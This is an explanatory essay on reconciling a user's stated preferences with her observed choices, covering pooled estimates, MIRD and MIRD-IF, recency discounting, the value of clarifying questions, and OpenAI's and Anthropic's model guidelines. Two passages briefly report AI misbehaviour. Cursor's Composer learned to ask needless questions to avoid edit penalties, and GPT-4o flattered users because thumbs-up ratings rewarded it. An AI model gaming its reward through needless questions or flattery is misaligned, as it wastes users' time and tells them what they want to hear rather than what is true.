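Pooling works well when the sources disagree only because of noise and the system knows how noisy each one is. It can go badly wrong when the system has misread one of them. Suppose the system infers from the user's statement that she wants 80 words and from her picks that she wants 200, each with a standard deviation of 10 words. If it treats the errors as independent and bell-shaped, and all lengths as equally likely at the start, the pooled estimate is 140 words with a standard deviation of about 7. The system is now more confident than it was with either source alone, but in a length that neither source supports.

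If both readings were right, the difference between the two estimates should have a standard deviation of about 14 words, so a gap of 120 words would almost never occur. The gap is therefore strong evidence that the system has misread at least one source. Pooling ignores this evidence because it assumes both likelihoods are correct. A developer could add a check for gaps this large, but would still have to decide what the system should do when it finds one.

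### Keeping several possibilities open

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that a system should become less certain when its sources conflict. In their example, an assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. Each flight is the best choice for some value of her time:

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
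|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

The assistant infers from Alice's statement that she values an hour at $9, and from her past bookings that she values it at about 11 cents. If it averages the two reward functions, it values an hour at $1 and books the $2 flight without asking her. If it keeps every value between the two open, all four flights remain possible, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say it should ask Alice before booking.

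Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the two sources by using the behaviour they lead to, instead of averaging the weights in their reward functions. It simulates a system that follows one source's reward function part of the time and the other's the rest of the time, then finds a single reward function that would explain the mixed behaviour. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of reward functions. Acting on any of them is at least as good for the person as acting on the worse of the two sources. If both sources lead to the same behaviour in some respect, such as using soap to wash dishes, every reward function in the range also leads to that behaviour.

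But plain MIRD can miss some intermediate trade-offs when the sources conflict on more than one feature, as they do here on price and time. A variant called MIRD-IF includes those trade-offs by considering every way of taking some weights from one source and the rest from the other. The drawback is that the system can then assume less about what the person wants.

MIRD and MIRD-IF led to different behaviour in a simulated kitchen. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. A system using MIRD made dough, because each source on its own would have led to cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it saved the flour in case both strong preferences were wrong. The better choice depends on how far the developer trusts the sources.

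An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can sometimes delay the decision without wasting time, by starting with work that is useful either way. If it doesn't know whether the user wants a short or a long answer, it could give a two-sentence answer with the details underneath. It can't delay in the same way once it has to send an email.

Keeping possibilities open also has drawbacks. In another kitchen test, systems using MIRD or MIRD-IF sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. The number of combinations in MIRD-IF can double with each extra feature on which the sources disagree, so 20 such features could give more than a million. Neither method helps if both sources are wrong in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in this small kitchen and left it to future work to test how well the spread of reward functions guides a system's questions.

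### Giving recent evidence more weight

If the user may have changed her mind, the system can give more weight to recent acts. A simple way is to multiply the weight of all earlier evidence by a fixed number, such as 0.9, whenever a new act arrives. Suppose she picks short answers 30 times and then starts to pick long ones. If all picks counted equally, she would need 30 long picks to cancel out the short ones, but with a factor of 0.9, the long picks outweigh them after seven.

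The system would react in the same way to seven long picks during one unusual week. It would also lose what it had learned about her preferences in situations that rarely arise, such as an annual report. Her statement would drop to about 0.5% of its original weight after 50 picks, even though she never withdrew it. A developer could exempt statements from the discount, but then an outdated statement would keep its full weight until she remembered to change it.

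How much to discount older evidence depends on how often people's preferences change, which is hard to know. The HorizonBench study found that most of the life events it followed didn't lead to large changes in preferences, so a system that forgets quickly may often discard good evidence. It would be safer for the system to ask the person about a run of unexpected picks.

### Deciding when to ask

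Asking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in what the system does next exceeds the cost of the interruption. If $y$ is the answer it could write and $a$ is the user's reply to its question, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid a]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[r(y)]$$

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants short answers, and an answer scores 1 if it is the right length and 0 if it isn't. If the assistant doesn't ask, it writes a short answer and expects to score 0.6. If it asks and she answers accurately, it scores 1, a gain of 0.4. If the interruption lowers the score by 0.5, asking isn't justified for a single answer. It is easily justified if her reply will apply to the next 20 answers, although the total gain is less than 20 times 0.4 because the assistant would have learned something from her behaviour anyway.

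Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she wants short answers, and that her replies are right only 80% of the time. If she said she wanted long ones, the probability that she does would rise from 10% to only 31%, so the assistant would still write a short answer. Asking her is then useless, even if it takes no effort, because no reply would change what the assistant does.

This calculation is only as reliable as the system's beliefs. After the pooling error described above, the assistant would be confident that she wants 140 words, so it would not ask. A system that still considers several possibilities is more likely to find that asking would help.

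The burden of an interruption is also hard to estimate. Anand and Saisubramanian specify it for their robot in advance and assume that the person's willingness to respond never changes. A real user may gladly answer a question on a quiet afternoon but ignore it when she has a train to catch. The question should also fit the current task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a household robot shouldn't ask about wall paint while it is baking a cake.

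If the system asks the user "Do you want short answers?", she will probably just repeat her original statement. Describing the conflict would be more useful: "You asked for short answers, but you usually pick the longer one. Should I write longer ones for some questions?" She could then say that the long answers were for work, or that the short ones left too much out. Her reply may still depend on how the question is worded. Developers also have to watch how often the system asks. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask needless questions to avoid being penalised for its edits.

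### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. A user can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction. Other defaults, called guidelines, can also be overridden by implicit evidence, including the user's history. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier.

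Under these rules, the user's picks could change the length of the model's answers if she had never mentioned length. They probably couldn't override her request for short answers, because a pick isn't an instruction. But the model is also supposed to set aside an instruction that seems mistaken, and her picking the long answer eight times out of ten might be a reason to think this one is.

OpenAI revised its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that they are now based on faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because style should suit each user, and that OpenAI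 treats a user's feedback and context as the evidence of what suits her. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it can use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her it is making that assumption and lets her correct it.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec limits what the model may infer about what users want. Users can ask it to adopt a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. That rule addresses the sort of flattery that users' thumbs-up ratings had rewarded in GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new text keeps the old distinction between explicit and implicit overrides. He also reports that the model should check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection. So OpenAI gives what users say priority over what they choose, but not unconditionally.

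The company says its current models don't yet fully follow the revised document. The rules for how a model should treat instructions also don't determine what its training rewards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Like Kleinberg and colleagues, OpenAI distinguishes how much time people spend from how much they benefit, but it still needs a way to tell which time is beneficial.

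Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude's character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's underlying goals and long-term wellbeing as well as what they ask for. This leaves more to Claude's judgement than a fixed rule would when a user asks for short answers but keeps picking long ones.
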